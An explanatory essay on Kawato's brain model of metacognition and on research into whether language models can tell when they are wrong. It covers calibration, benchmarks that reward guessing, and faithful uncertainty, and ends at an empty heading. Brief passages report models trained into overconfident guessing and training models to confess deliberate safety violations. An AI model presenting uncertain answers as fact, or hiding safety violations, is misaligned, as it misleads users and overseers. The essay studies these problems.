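# Mitsuo Kawato on metacognition and trustworthy AI

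## Who Kawato is and what he has said about metacognition in AI

Mitsuo Kawato (川人光男) is a Japanese computational neuroscientist who builds mathematical models of what the brain computes and tests them against recordings from animals and people. He works at the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International (ATR) near Kyoto and became known for a theory of how the brain learns to control the body. More recently he has studied metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, which includes judging how likely one is to be right and acting on that judgement. He and his ATR colleague Aurelio Cortese have proposed a model of how the brain does this, and they expect that machines built on it could also have metacognition.

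Metacognition could matter to people who worry about whether they can trust AI. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can state falsehoods as fluently as facts, and a model that could detect which of its answers were likely to be wrong would be safer to rely on. This argument about trust extends the one Kawato has made in print, which is that metacognition would let machines learn large problems from few examples.

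### From the cerebellum to metacognition

Kawato earned a physics degree at Tokyo University in 1976 and a doctorate in biophysical engineering at Osaka University in 1981, according to his Collège de France CV, *Mitsuo Kawato*. He taught at Osaka until 1988, then moved to ATR, where he became director of the Computational Neuroscience Laboratories in 2003. He won the Japan Academy Prize in 2022.

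His best-known work is on internal models. *From internal models toward metacognitive AI* (Kawato and Cortese, 2021) defines these as neural networks in the brain that simulate some aspect of the external world. A forward model predicts the movement that a motor command will produce, and an inverse model computes the command needed to produce a desired movement. Someone with a good inverse model of their arm can reach for a cup in one smooth motion, without waiting to see each error along the way.

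Learning a forward model is fairly easy, because the senses soon show whether its prediction was right. Inverse models are harder to learn because the brain has no correct command to compare against. In 1987 Kawato and two colleagues proposed that the brain uses the body's existing feedback loops, which correct a limb when it strays, and takes their corrections as a rough measure of the inverse model's error. As the inverse model improves, the feedback loops have less to correct. Later support came from recordings in the monkey cerebellum (a structure at the back of the brain) during eye movements, and from brain scans of people learning to use a new tool. The idea has also spread well beyond movement. *Consensus Paper* (Kakei, Bostan and colleagues, 2026), which Kawato co-wrote, describes a consensus that the cerebellum also takes part in complex cognitive and emotional functions.

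Kawato also put these models into robots. *What we can learn from robots*, a 2004 profile in MIT Technology Review, describes him opening a conference talk by shuffling across the stage in imitation of the humanoid robots of the day. His point was that scientists who really understood how the brain controls the body could build something that moved better. ATR's page on his research describes the method as embedding models of the brain in robots. It highlights an experiment that connected a monkey at Duke University to a humanoid at ATR over the internet, using a brain-machine interface to drive the robot's walking. Robots matter for what came later because they fall over and break, which makes it hard for them to learn by brute repetition.

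Kawato came to metacognition through a technique called decoded neurofeedback. A scanner records a person's brain activity, a trained classifier estimates how closely the activity matches a target pattern, and the person receives a reward for a close match, usually without knowing what the target is. Kawato's group used the technique to test whether a pattern of brain activity causes a mental state or merely accompanies it. In 2016 Cortese, Kawato, the consciousness researcher Hakwan Lau and two others reported that they could use it to shift how confident people felt about a visual judgement without changing how well they performed. In 2020 Cortese, Lau and Kawato published a brain-imaging experiment that linked confidence to learning, and the model of metacognition came a year later.

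### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

If confidence can differ from accuracy, good confidence needs a careful definition. The ATR poster *Metacognition and Adaptive Behaviour* defines metacognition as "cognition of cognition" and treats reports of confidence as the behavioural measure of it. Confidence is a person's or machine's estimate of the chance that an answer is correct, whether stated or only held internally.

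Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated system is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, and on 90% of those it gives with 90% confidence. A user could want more than this, as can be illustrated with three imaginary systems that each answer the same 1,000 questions and get 700 right.

| System | Answers | Stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
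| A | 1,000 | 70% | 700 |
| B | 600 | 90% | 540 |
| B | 400 | 40% | 160 |
| C | 600 | 99% | 540 |
| C | 400 | 80% | 160 |

System A is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless as a guide, because it gives the same 70% confidence to its 300 wrong answers and its 700 right ones. System B is also perfectly calibrated, but 240 of its 300 errors are among its low-confidence answers. A user with time to check 400 answers would check those and miss only 60 errors. With System A, the same user would have to pick 400 answers at random, and would catch about 120 errors and miss the other 180.

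System B has discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, and System A lacks it. System C discriminates as well as B, since it sorts the questions into the same two groups, but its confidence levels are far too high. A user who accepted every answer above 75% would accept all 300 of C's errors, but only 60 of B's. So users need discrimination to know which answers to doubt, and they also need calibration to know how much to doubt them.

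The experiments behind Kawato's proposal mostly concern discrimination. Kawato and Cortese describe a participant's metacognitive ability as how well their confidence ratings estimate the correctness of their decisions. Participants gave those ratings on a scale of one to four. Because a "three" corresponds to no particular percentage, the ratings can show whether people feel surer when they are right, but not whether they are calibrated in the sense above.

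Two more terms, hallucination and alignment, belong to AI rather than neuroscience. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. A model would need discrimination to catch its own hallucinations, by lowering its confidence or declining to answer. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, within acceptable limits. Alignment concerns a system's aims, whereas the other terms here concern its accuracy and its estimate of that accuracy.

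### What Kawato has said about AI, by date

In *脳科学と人工知能* ("Brain science and artificial intelligence"), presented at an ATR open day in November 2016, Kawato (2016) summed up the AI of the time as machine learning plus big data plus fast computing. He also joked that what people mean by "AI" depends on their age, from symbol processing for those over seventy to deep learning for those in their twenties.

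The statement that comes closest to addressing trust is in ATR's Japanese press release of 31 August 2020 on the experiment with Cortese and Lau, *意識下の強化学習能力をメタ認知で開花させる* (roughly, "Metacognition makes the capacity for subconscious reinforcement learning bloom"). A glossary note explains that metacognition also monitors how real or reliable our perceptions, decisions, memories and even thoughts are. A trustworthy machine would need that ability, but the release applies it to problem solving. ATR expected that an AI in which a self-monitoring module works with a reinforcement-learning unit (a part that learns by trial and error from rewards) would solve problems in a more human way.

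In a short passage on ethics in the same release, ATR wrote that understanding how people learn complex problems from few examples is harmless in itself, but that various problems could arise if that understanding went into new AI that reached a level comparable to humans. This safety concern weighs against the argument for trust, because the release presents metacognition as part of what would make AI more capable, and the concern is about greater capability.

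Kawato made his case about learning most fully in a talk on 23 March 2021 at RIKEN, the Japanese research institute whose AI centre he advised. In the talk, *脳が少数サンプルから学習する仕組み* ("How the brain learns from few samples"), he argued that if artificial intelligence means the artificial reproduction of human intelligence, it does not exist. Engineers had copied small pieces of human intelligence, such as arithmetic, deduction and search, but not yet attention, concept formation or consciousness, among other things. He thought neuroscience could help with these. His example was the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for rescue robots, where most of the machines fell and the rest were painfully slow. A humanoid is hard to simulate and breaks when it falls, so it can't collect the huge number of trials he thought deep neural networks needed.

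The mathematics behind this fits on one slide. A classical result in learning theory puts the generalisation error, meaning the error on cases the learner has not seen, at

e = d / (2n)

where d is the number of degrees of freedom (roughly, how many adjustable parts the learner has) and n is the number of training examples. To bring the error down to 0.05, a learner with 1,000 adjustable parts needs 10,000 examples, and a learner with 10 parts needs 100. The brain is on the wrong end of this formula. Kawato and Cortese count at least a billion modifiable synapses in a single small zone of the cerebellum, so that one example per synapse, at one per second, would take more than thirty years. Yet animals pick up new skills within a few hundred trials. Since n can't grow, Kawato told the RIKEN audience, the only way out is to shrink d.

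He listed several ways in which a brain might do that. It could, for instance, divide a problem among specialised modules, work at several levels of detail, or synchronise the firing of its neurons. He also listed metacognition, along with other higher functions such as attention and episodic memory. The idea is that a brain that can judge which of its own parts suit a problem can ignore the rest, and so has a much smaller problem to learn. Kawato concluded from this that metacognition should play an important role in the next generation of AI learning algorithms. He did not mention trust or safety in his slides.

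The paper with Cortese followed in October 2021. It develops the idea into a specific model, in which a network in the prefrontal cortex compares the brain's modules and selects the reliable ones. It also predicts a new generation of AI with "metacognition, consciousness, and learning capability from small samples". Here too, the words trust, hallucination and alignment do not appear. Kawato and Cortese also concede that newer estimates, prompted by the success of deep learning, put a much looser limit on the number of examples a large network needs, which weakens their case a little. The lab's recruitment page, CiNet's *Mitsuo Kawato*, is undated but cites the 2021 paper, and it omits this concession. On that page, the lab still tells students that current AI needs as many training samples as it has parameters, and gives this as the reason to study metacognition.

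All of this came before ChatGPT made hallucination a widely known problem at the end of 2022, so what Kawato has said since then matters more, but there is little to report. *The cognitive reality monitoring network and theories of consciousness* (Cortese and Kawato, February 2024) places the earlier model among theories of consciousness. A government grant on metacognition, described in KAKEN's *Metacognitive control of the neural signals that shape behaviour changes*, runs from 2022 to 2027 with Cortese as leader and Kawato as co-investigator. It concerns how mice and people change their behaviour. For these years, ATR's *Mitsuo Kawato Publication List* (revised 28 November 2025) consists mostly of work on psychiatry, brain imaging and the cerebellum. One title from 2024 mentions generative AI, as part of a brain-scanning system, but no title mentions language models, hallucination, trust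 or alignment.

Searches in Japanese and English for talks, interviews and books from 2023 to 2026 found no statement by Kawato on those subjects either. He may well have made one in a lecture or a Japanese magazine, since such remarks are harder to trace than papers, but his published argument for metacognition in AI is about learning.

Other neuroscientists have made two related arguments that Kawato has not. Ryota Kanai, who founded the Tokyo company Araya, proposed giving AI metacognition so that people could ask a system why it did what it did, as Mind Matters reported in *Neuroscientist: Conscious AI Is Not an Insurmountable Problem* (2021). His proposal is close to an argument for trust, though he wanted explanations rather than estimates of reliability. *The brain-AI convergence*, which Kawato's former co-author Shogo Ohmae posted in December 2025, directly compares the brain's internal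 models with language models.

### The argument for trust, step by step

Put together from these pieces, the case that metacognition would make AI more trustworthy runs as follows.

1. Every capable system makes errors. This is a general premise about AI and people alike, and Kawato's case does not depend on it.

2. Users therefore need to know when to rely on an answer and when to check it. This step isn't Kawato's either. The users of an AI system play no part in his talk or in the 2021 paper, where the one who benefits from metacognition is the learner itself.

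3. To know this, users need the system to have an internal estimate of its own reliability. Kawato's model contains such an estimate, but he uses it to choose between modules, and the idea of reporting it to somebody else is an addition. The step is also too strong as it stands. A user can learn a good deal from a system's track record on similar questions, or from a second system that checks the first. An internal estimate is most valuable where neither exists.

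4. Brains appear to compute an estimate of this kind. This is Kawato's own claim, with Cortese and Lau, and it has experimental support: in the 2020 study, people whose confidence tracked their accuracy more closely also learned better.

5. Machines should compute one too. Kawato agrees that AI should have metacognition, but he gets there from step 4 alone, on the grounds that a machine with metacognition would need fewer examples to learn.

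## How Kawato's brain model estimates its own reliability

Step 4 of the argument is that brains estimate their own reliability. In 2021, Kawato and Cortese proposed that they do this through a cognitive reality monitoring network (CRMN). In their model, the cortex is divided into many modules, each representing an aspect of the world or the body, such as an object's motion or a finger's position. The CRMN sits in the prefrontal cortex and selects modules based on the errors it receives from them.

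### From mismatch to responsibility signal

Each module contains a generative model and an inverse model, which compute in opposite directions. In vision, the inverse model infers the causes of an image, such as an object's shape and the light falling on it, and the generative model predicts the image from those causes. If both models are accurate and suit the situation, their results should agree, and any difference between them is the mismatch. In the motor areas, these are the forward and inverse models from Kawato's earlier work, and the mismatch is the difference between the desired and predicted positions.

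A large mismatch can mean that the module has learned one of its models badly, or that the module is irrelevant to the task. For example, an animal trying to tell prey from predator by smell in total darkness will have large mismatches in its visual modules, however good its eyesight is.

Each module also has a reward prediction error, δ, which is the difference between the reward it predicted and the reward that arrived. Modules compute this together with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help it learn from rewards. Kawato and Cortese add the two kinds of error to get the cognitive prediction error, e:

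e² = mismatch² + w δ²

The weight w sets how much rewards count. If w is 1, a squared mismatch of 0.3 and a squared reward error of 0.2 give an e² of 0.5.

The prefrontal network then turns the errors into responsibility signals. The signal for module i is

λᵢ = exp(−eᵢ²/σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−eⱼ²/σ²)

The exponential gives modules with small errors a large score, and dividing by the sum over all modules makes the signals add up to 1. The constant σ² sets how strongly errors lower the score. When it is small, a module whose error is slightly smaller than the others' gets nearly all the responsibility.

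Modules with high signals drive perception and action, and they also learn the most from each experience. The other modules are largely left out, which is meant to let the model learn from few examples. Dividing responsibility among modules goes back to the mixture-of-experts networks of the early 1990s, whose descendants include some of today's language models. The early networks chose a module by comparing its output with a correct answer. The CRMN mostly uses agreement inside each module, which Kawato and Cortese think is more practical in a brain with many layers between the senses and the prefrontal cortex.

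At the higher levels of the cortex, the network also multiplies the score from the formula by a prior, which is a guess at the responsibility signal made without using any errors. For example, someone who walks into a dark room knows without trying their visual modules that they won't be much use. The prior starts out flat or random and learns with the actual responsibility signals as its targets.

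Finally, the network computes the entropy of the signals:

S = −Σ λ ln λ

With three modules, entropy runs from 0, when one module has all the responsibility, to about 1.10, when they share it equally.

Kawato and Cortese identify metacognition with the individual responsibility signals, and consciousness with the entropy of all the signals together. When entropy is low, a person becomes conscious of whatever the dominant module represents. In 2024 they predicted that, because the signals run in parallel, people should be able to judge their confidence in several features of an image as quickly and as well as in one. They also hold that metacognition can occur without consciousness. If so, a machine could have metacognition in their sense without being conscious.

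### Learning without a teacher

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) partly inspired the CRMN. In these AI systems, one network produces fake images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. In 2019 Samuel Gershman and Hakwan Lau independently suggested that the prefrontal cortex does a similar job, separating activity that reflects the outside world from activity the brain generates itself.

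Kawato and Cortese thought this left out where the brain would get its training labels. A discriminator learns from examples labelled "real" or "fake". In a computer, these labels are readily available because the program generates the fake images itself, but they saw no source for them in the brain. Assuming one would mean assuming a homunculus, a little person in the head who already knows the answer. The CRMN uses mismatches instead of labels. Each module computes its own mismatch, the mismatches determine the responsibility signals, and those signals train the prior.

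Kawato's model still needs rewards from the outside world, because mismatch only measures whether its inverse and generative models agree. A bump lit from below and a dent lit from above can produce the same shading. If the inverse model infers a bump where there is a dent, the generative model will still predict the image correctly, so the mismatch will be zero even though the perception is wrong.

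### Why low entropy can mislead

The division in the formula for λ causes a more serious problem with using the CRMN to estimate reliability. The table applies the formula to three imaginary systems with three modules each. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Kawato and Cortese. The calculations set σ² to 1 and leave out the prior.

| System | Squared errors | Responsibility signals | Entropy |
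|---|---|---|---|
| One good module | 0.5, 2, 3 | 0.77, 0.17, 0.06 | 0.68 |
| All modules poor | 10, 14, 15 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.13 |
| All modules good | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |

The system whose modules are all poor appears the most certain of the three. Its best module has twenty times the squared error of the best module in the top row, yet it gets 98% of the responsibility because the other modules are even worse. The system whose modules are all good has the highest possible entropy. Kawato and Cortese interpret high entropy as a sign that no module suits the situation, but in this system every module suits it.

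This happens because the signals depend only on the differences between squared errors. If every squared error went up by 100, the factor exp(−100) would appear in both the top and the bottom of the fraction and cancel, so the signals would stay the same.

Under standard assumptions about noise, λ is the probability that a module is the right one, given that exactly one of them is right. This suits the CRMN's purpose, which is to choose between modules, but λ is a poor guide to whether the chosen module can be trusted, especially in unfamiliar situations, where all of the modules may be bad.

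Training could make this worse. Kawato and Cortese propose that rewards and entropy minimisation drive all learning in the model, but entropy also falls when the losing modules get worse. If the two weaker modules in the middle row deteriorated from 14 and 15 to 16 and 17, entropy would drop from 0.13 to 0.02 even though no module had improved. Only the rewards would counteract this.

A learned prior probably couldn't fix the problem, because it is trained to match the responsibility signals. It would learn which module usually gets the most responsibility, and would keep favouring the module with a squared error of 10. An inherited prior is more promising. Cortese and Kawato write that priors also arise from genetics and evolution, so an animal might be born with low priors for all its modules in situations that were dangerous for its ancestors.

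This would only work if all the signals could be low at once, and the 2021 equations don't make clear whether they can. They multiply the prior by the score without rescaling the results to add up to 1. If rescaling is intended, equally low priors cancel out just as equally large errors do. If it isn't, the learned prior would shrink towards zero, because its target is always its current value times a number below 1.

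An absolute threshold on the error would work better. One way to build it in is to add a fourth option, "none of these", with a fixed squared error of 4. In the system with one good module, this option would take about 2% of the responsibility and change little. In the system with only poor modules it would take 99.7%, and the system could then decline to answer or ask for help. (Entropy would still be low, so the system would have to look at which option had won.)

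A developer would have to choose the threshold of 4, though, and a squared error of 4 might be trivial for a module that represents colour but disastrous for one that controls balance. To set the threshold sensibly, the developer would need to check each module's answers against the truth and learn how often it is right at each level of error. This calibration would bring back some of the outside teaching that the CRMN was designed to avoid.

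### The 2020 experiment

Kawato and Cortese's main evidence for the model is the earlier brain-imaging experiment on confidence and learning. In *Unconscious reinforcement learning of hidden brain states supported by confidence*, Cortese, Lau and Kawato (2020) analysed 18 people who played a gambling game in a scanner. Unknown to the players, the better bet depended on a pattern in their own brain activity.

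In a first session, participants had their brains scanned while they watched moving dots, said whether they were drifting left or right, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers used the scans to train a decoder, a program that classified brain activity as "left" or "right". It was correct about 70% of the time for the half of participants whose visual cortex it used, and about 66% for the other half, where it used the prefrontal cortex.

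The gambling sessions began about a week later. In each trial, participants saw a blank screen for six seconds and then dots that moved at random. They reported a direction anyway, rated their confidence in it, and bet on option A or option B. The decoder had classified their brain activity from before the dots appeared. If the result was "left", one option had an 80% chance of paying 30 yen and the other had a 20% chance. If it was "right", the odds were reversed.

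Participants learned only a little. In the first session, of roughly 120 trials, they chose the better option 52.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. In the second, of roughly 135 trials, they chose it 53.9% of the time, which was significantly better than guessing (P = 0.003). The improvement between sessions was not significant. At 53.9%, a player wins about two more bets per hundred than someone who guesses. In a third session, the dots gradually began to show the decoded direction. Sixteen of the 18 participants worked out the rule, and the rate of better choices rose to 71%.

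Descriptions of this result have tended to make it sound stronger than it was. Kawato's RIKEN slides, for example, describe people as solving a problem on the order of ten billion in size within a few hundred trials, although "solving" is a strong word for a result of 54%.

Confidence was related to learning in several ways, of which Kawato and Cortese emphasise three:

- **Between people.** Participants whose confidence had tracked their accuracy more closely in the first dots session did better in the first two gambling sessions (r = 0.56, P = 0.017). With 18 people this is imprecise, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.81. The score was each person's baseline across the two sessions, so it measures how well they did and not how fast they improved.
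- **Between trials.** In the second session, each extra point of confidence went with a rise of about 5 percentage points in the chance of choosing the better option (P = 0.004). Higher confidence also went with smaller reward prediction errors. Neither link was present in the first session.
- **Between brain areas.** The researchers decoded confidence from the prefrontal cortex and the size of the reward prediction error from the basal ganglia. The two became more closely associated from each session to the next.

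The link between brain areas is the weakest of these. The decoder for reward prediction error was right only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For each participant, the researchers also tried nine time windows for decoding confidence and kept the one with the strongest association. This selection inflates the association in every session, although it doesn't obviously explain why the association grew.

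It is also odd that confidence predicted the bet at all, because participants were rating their confidence in the direction of dots that had no direction. In the second session, the link between confidence and whether the reported direction matched the decoder's was not statistically significant (P = 0.078). Cortese and colleagues suggest that people can track their own performance without being aware of what they are tracking. Some of their checks support a real effect. When new participants received the same sequences of trials without the link to their own brain activity, the association between confidence and choices did not appear.

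### What the experiment can show about machines

In the reports that Nature Communications published alongside the paper, one reviewer called the study rather beautiful, but the other two made the main objection, that it did not show that confidence helps people learn. Confidence could simply reflect learning that has already succeeded, as a speedometer reflects a car's speed without affecting it. One of these two reviewers also thought that many of the results passed only a permissive statistical threshold, and recommended repeating the experiment with new participants.

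The researchers replied that their main question was whether people could learn the task at all, and they softened their claims about metacognition. They still defended the idea that confidence helps learning, pointing out that they had measured metacognitive ability a week before the gambling began and that winning or losing one bet did not affect confidence on the next trial. These points are reasonable but don't settle the matter, because people who are more attentive in general might be better both at judging their own accuracy and at learning to gamble. An experiment could test this by changing people's confidence without changing their accuracy, as Kawato's group did in 2016, and seeing whether learning changes too.

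The published paper acknowledges that its evidence is correlational. In a press release the same day, ATR went further and announced that metacognition had turned out to be necessary for learning large problems from few examples. In a later poster, ATR stayed closer to the evidence and hypothesized that metacognition helps people learn.

The experiment did not measure mismatches, responsibility signals or entropy, so it can't show that the brain uses the CRMN's formula rather than some other way of computing confidence. Kawato and Cortese say only that the results are compatible with their model. Even a clear causal result in people might not apply to machines, because brains work under constraints that machines may not share. A robot has few chances to practise, so it might benefit as people do, but a program that can run a million simulated trials overnight has less need for that benefit.

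The experiment does give a reason to try the idea. Once someone has built a machine, researchers could answer the causal question fairly easily by switching off the responsibility signals and checking whether it learns more slowly. They could also give the machine tasks that none of its modules can handle and check whether its confidence falls.

### Has anyone built it?

In 2021, Kawato and Cortese planned, as a first step, to simulate a simplified CRMN as a mixture of experts and compare it with people's behaviour in another learning experiment. An ATR poster about the gambling study also described plans to test its ideas in artificial agents.

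In 2024 Cortese and Kawato still listed such simulations under future experiments. They also named obstacles to finding the model's quantities in a real brain. Researchers mostly can't observe the paired models directly, don't know where one module ends and the next begins, and have no good description of how the brain gets from raw sensation to abstract ideas. These obstacles would not prevent a simulation, in which the programmer defines the modules.

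The nearest thing to an implementation is a prototype of a computational model with metacognition. The team on an ATR project funded by Japan's defence ministry had built it by October 2023, according to a review of the project. They had also decoded from brain scans a "metacognitive responsibility signal", the weight that the model gives to each cognitive function. The review does not describe the prototype's architecture, task or results. The evaluators judged the project to be on schedule, but one comment was that its model of metacognition rested on a very limited set of cognitive phenomena, and another was that the model should be clearer and more quantitative.

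The available records contain no published simulation of the CRMN or trained network based on it. The KAKEN entry for Cortese and Kawato's current grant lists 24 products from its first two years, including the 2024 theory paper, but no such simulation. The computational model described in most detail in the entry is of the cerebellum, and reproduces how mice learn when to lick for a reward. The defence-funded work has continued with people rather than machines. ATR's *メタ認知のEEG-fMRI同時計測と日常環境BMIトレーニング* (roughly, "Simultaneous EEG-fMRI measurement of metacognition and brain-machine interface training in everyday settings") describes a system that decodes a person's confidence from electrodes on the scalp and shows it to them through the movements of a robot, which has no metacognition of its own. The aim is to train the person's metacognition.

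## Whether language models can know when they are wrong

Language models have no CRMN, but they already produce several signals that could help them catch their own hallucinations. The most basic is the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). A language model writes by scoring every possible next token, turning the scores into probabilities and picking a token. The conversion has the same form as the formula for responsibility signals, so a token can get a high probability just because the alternatives scored even worse. Training partly makes up for this, because developers adjust the model until its probabilities match the words that actually came next in the training text. The CRMN's equations include no such step. However, that text isn't always true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in one leading theory of hallucination, a fact is anything that the training documents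 can contain.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This is the closest equivalent to the CRMN's mismatch, because it compares a system's outputs with each other and doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Like the mismatch, it can miss consistent errors, since a language model can give the same wrong date ten times out of ten. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, note that psychologists have a similar theory that people's confidence depends on how much the candidate answers in their minds agree.

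Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answer is right. Like the CRMN, a probe uses information from inside the system, but it learns from answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.

Finally, a user can ask the model how sure it is. Stated confidence is the easiest signal to get, but Steyvers and Peters report that token probabilities are consistently better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The rating scale is part of the problem. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which more than 75% of the ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on three values. A scale of 0 to 20 produced more informative ratings.

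Mixture-of-experts models share an ancestor with the CRMN, but that doesn't give them a head start in detecting their own errors. Some layers of such a model contain many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The router chooses before the experts have run, so it can't take into account how well they do or check their output against the world. The router's weights therefore resemble the CRMN's prior more than its responsibility signals. A model can route a question about an obscure person decisively and still get the person's birthday wrong.

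Steyvers and Peters describe a more basic difference between people and language models. Psychologists generally think that people judge their confidence in an answer by making a separate, second-order evaluation of the processing that led to it. Language models may not make such an evaluation unless their architecture includes one or they are prompted to make one. The CRMN is a proposed architecture that includes one.

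### How good the signals are

Even without a separate evaluator, models assess their own answers fairly well on simple tasks. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative. The models answered at least 10,000 items per task and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

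A model that does well on a task will usually also be good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. To correct for this, the researchers used a measure from psychology called the M-ratio, which compares how well the model's confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones with how well they could, given its performance on the task. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the available information. The models scored between about 0.65 and 0.90. When warned in the prompt that one of the two answers was risky, the models mostly became less likely to give it. Servajean and Servajean acknowledge that they did not study hallucination, in which models make errors with high confidence.

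For factual questions, researchers often measure discrimination with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Of the three imaginary systems introduced earlier, System A scores 0.5 and System B scores 0.79. Real models are often close to System B. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) cites a study that found an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks.

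People are not clearly better than language models at knowing when they are wrong. Steyvers and Peters report that when both do the same task, both tend to be overconfident, and both can tell their right answers from their wrong ones about equally well. People adjust their confidence after seeing how they did, but the models in one study that Liu and colleagues describe struggled to do so.

### Why models guess

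One view is that language models state falsehoods as facts, even if they have usable signals that they are wrong, because training and grading teach them to. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces the problem to two stages of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that producing only valid statements is harder than telling valid statements from invalid ones. Roughly,

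error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate

where the misclassification rate is how often the model would err if someone used its probabilities to sort a half-and-half mix of valid and invalid statements. (The full inequality subtracts two terms, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model is calibrated.)

For example, no pattern links people to their birthdays, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't seen. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is Alan Turing's classical estimate of how much the text leaves out. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if everything in its training text is true.

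This does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. They think models don't do this because developers try to raise their benchmark scores during post-training, when the model is refined. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives only partial credit.

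Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in each question and to penalise wrong answers to match. A right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3. (The paper prints 2 at this point, but its formula gives 3.) A model whose chance of being right is p can then expect to score

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is positive only if p is above 0.75. At 80% confidence, answering gains 0.2 points on average, and at 70% it loses 0.2.

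The table applies this rule to the three imaginary systems, each of which answers only when its stated confidence is above 75%.

| System | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: calibrated, no discrimination | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: calibrated, discriminates | 600 | 540 | 60 | 360 |
| C: discriminates, overconfident | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | −200 |

Under ordinary grading, all three systems would score 700 by answering everything, and System B would drop to 540 if it declined the 400 questions it was unsure of. The new rule rewards System B's caution and penalises System C for overconfidence, but it can't give System A any discrimination. System A can only decline every question, including the 700 it would have got right.

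Some evidence suggests that post-training turns models into something like System C. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning (training by reward). Post-training may affect discrimination less. Liu and colleagues describe a comparison of Llama 3 models in which the versions before and after post-training discriminated almost equally well, and the M-ratio fell only slightly. If that holds for other models, developers could fix much of the problem by correcting the confidence levels. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under their scoring rule, though, so they can't say how much hallucination the rule would prevent.

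### The cost of abstention

Yona and colleagues doubt that language models have much untapped ability to tell their correct answers from their wrong ones. They argue that models have become more factual mostly by learning more facts, and only a little by getting better at telling what they know from what they don't. They conjecture that models may be unable to fully separate truths from errors, however developers train them.

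They support this with AUROC values from earlier studies, which mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. To show the effect of such values, they simulated 25,000 answers from an almost perfectly calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing wrong answers from 25% to 5% of all questions meant discarding 52% of the right answers.

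Per 1,000 questions, the wrong answers fall from 250 to 50 and the right ones from 750 to 360, so about one in eight of the answers given is still wrong. With an AUROC of 0.85, the model would have to discard about 28% of its right answers. That loss falls below 5% only at an AUROC of about 0.95, which Yona and colleagues say is far above any reported method for questions of this kind. The exact losses depend on the confidence distributions they assumed, but some version of this trade-off applies to any model with weak discrimination.

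They also mention attempts to train models to confess their failures. The training worked for deliberate safety violations but not for hallucinations, as you would expect if the models had no internal sign that those answers were false. Research with probes also suggests this, since probes often fail on kinds of questions they weren't trained on. Neither result is conclusive. Yona and colleagues concede that better probes might find signals that current ones miss, and several of the models behind their AUROC figures are now old.

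Their solution, which they call faithful uncertainty, is for models to answer and say how unsure they are. They measure a model's internal confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly and counting how many answers contradict its original one. They then compare internal confidence with how confident the original answer sounds to a reader. If four out of ten repeated answers contradict the original, internal confidence is 0.6. An original answer that reads as 95% certain would then have a faithfulness of 1 − |0.95 − 0.6|, or 0.65, while one that reads as 60% certain would have a faithfulness of 1. They adjust the scores for how often a model is confident, so that 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to internal confidence. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

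Faithful uncertainty is an easier goal than eliminating errors because the model only has to match its words to its own behaviour, not to the world. It also preserves right answers that abstention would lose. If a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, abstaining on all of them avoids 40 errors but loses 60 right answers. Hedging keeps those 60, and the 40 errors are no longer hallucinations because the model doesn't present them as fact.

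The user still has to work out which 40 are wrong. With faithful uncertainty, poor discrimination leads to more time spent checking instead of lost answers, which may suit a researcher who can look things up in a library better than a patient using a chatbot. It also leaves in place the errors that a model makes consistently, because a model that always gives the same wrong date is being faithful when it sounds certain. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge can fix them.

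Faithful hedging is also hard to teach. Developers can train a model on examples of when to say "I'm not sure", but the right examples depend on what that particular model has learned, which changes during training. The examples may therefore teach it to express false doubt about a fact it has learned.

### What the newest models do

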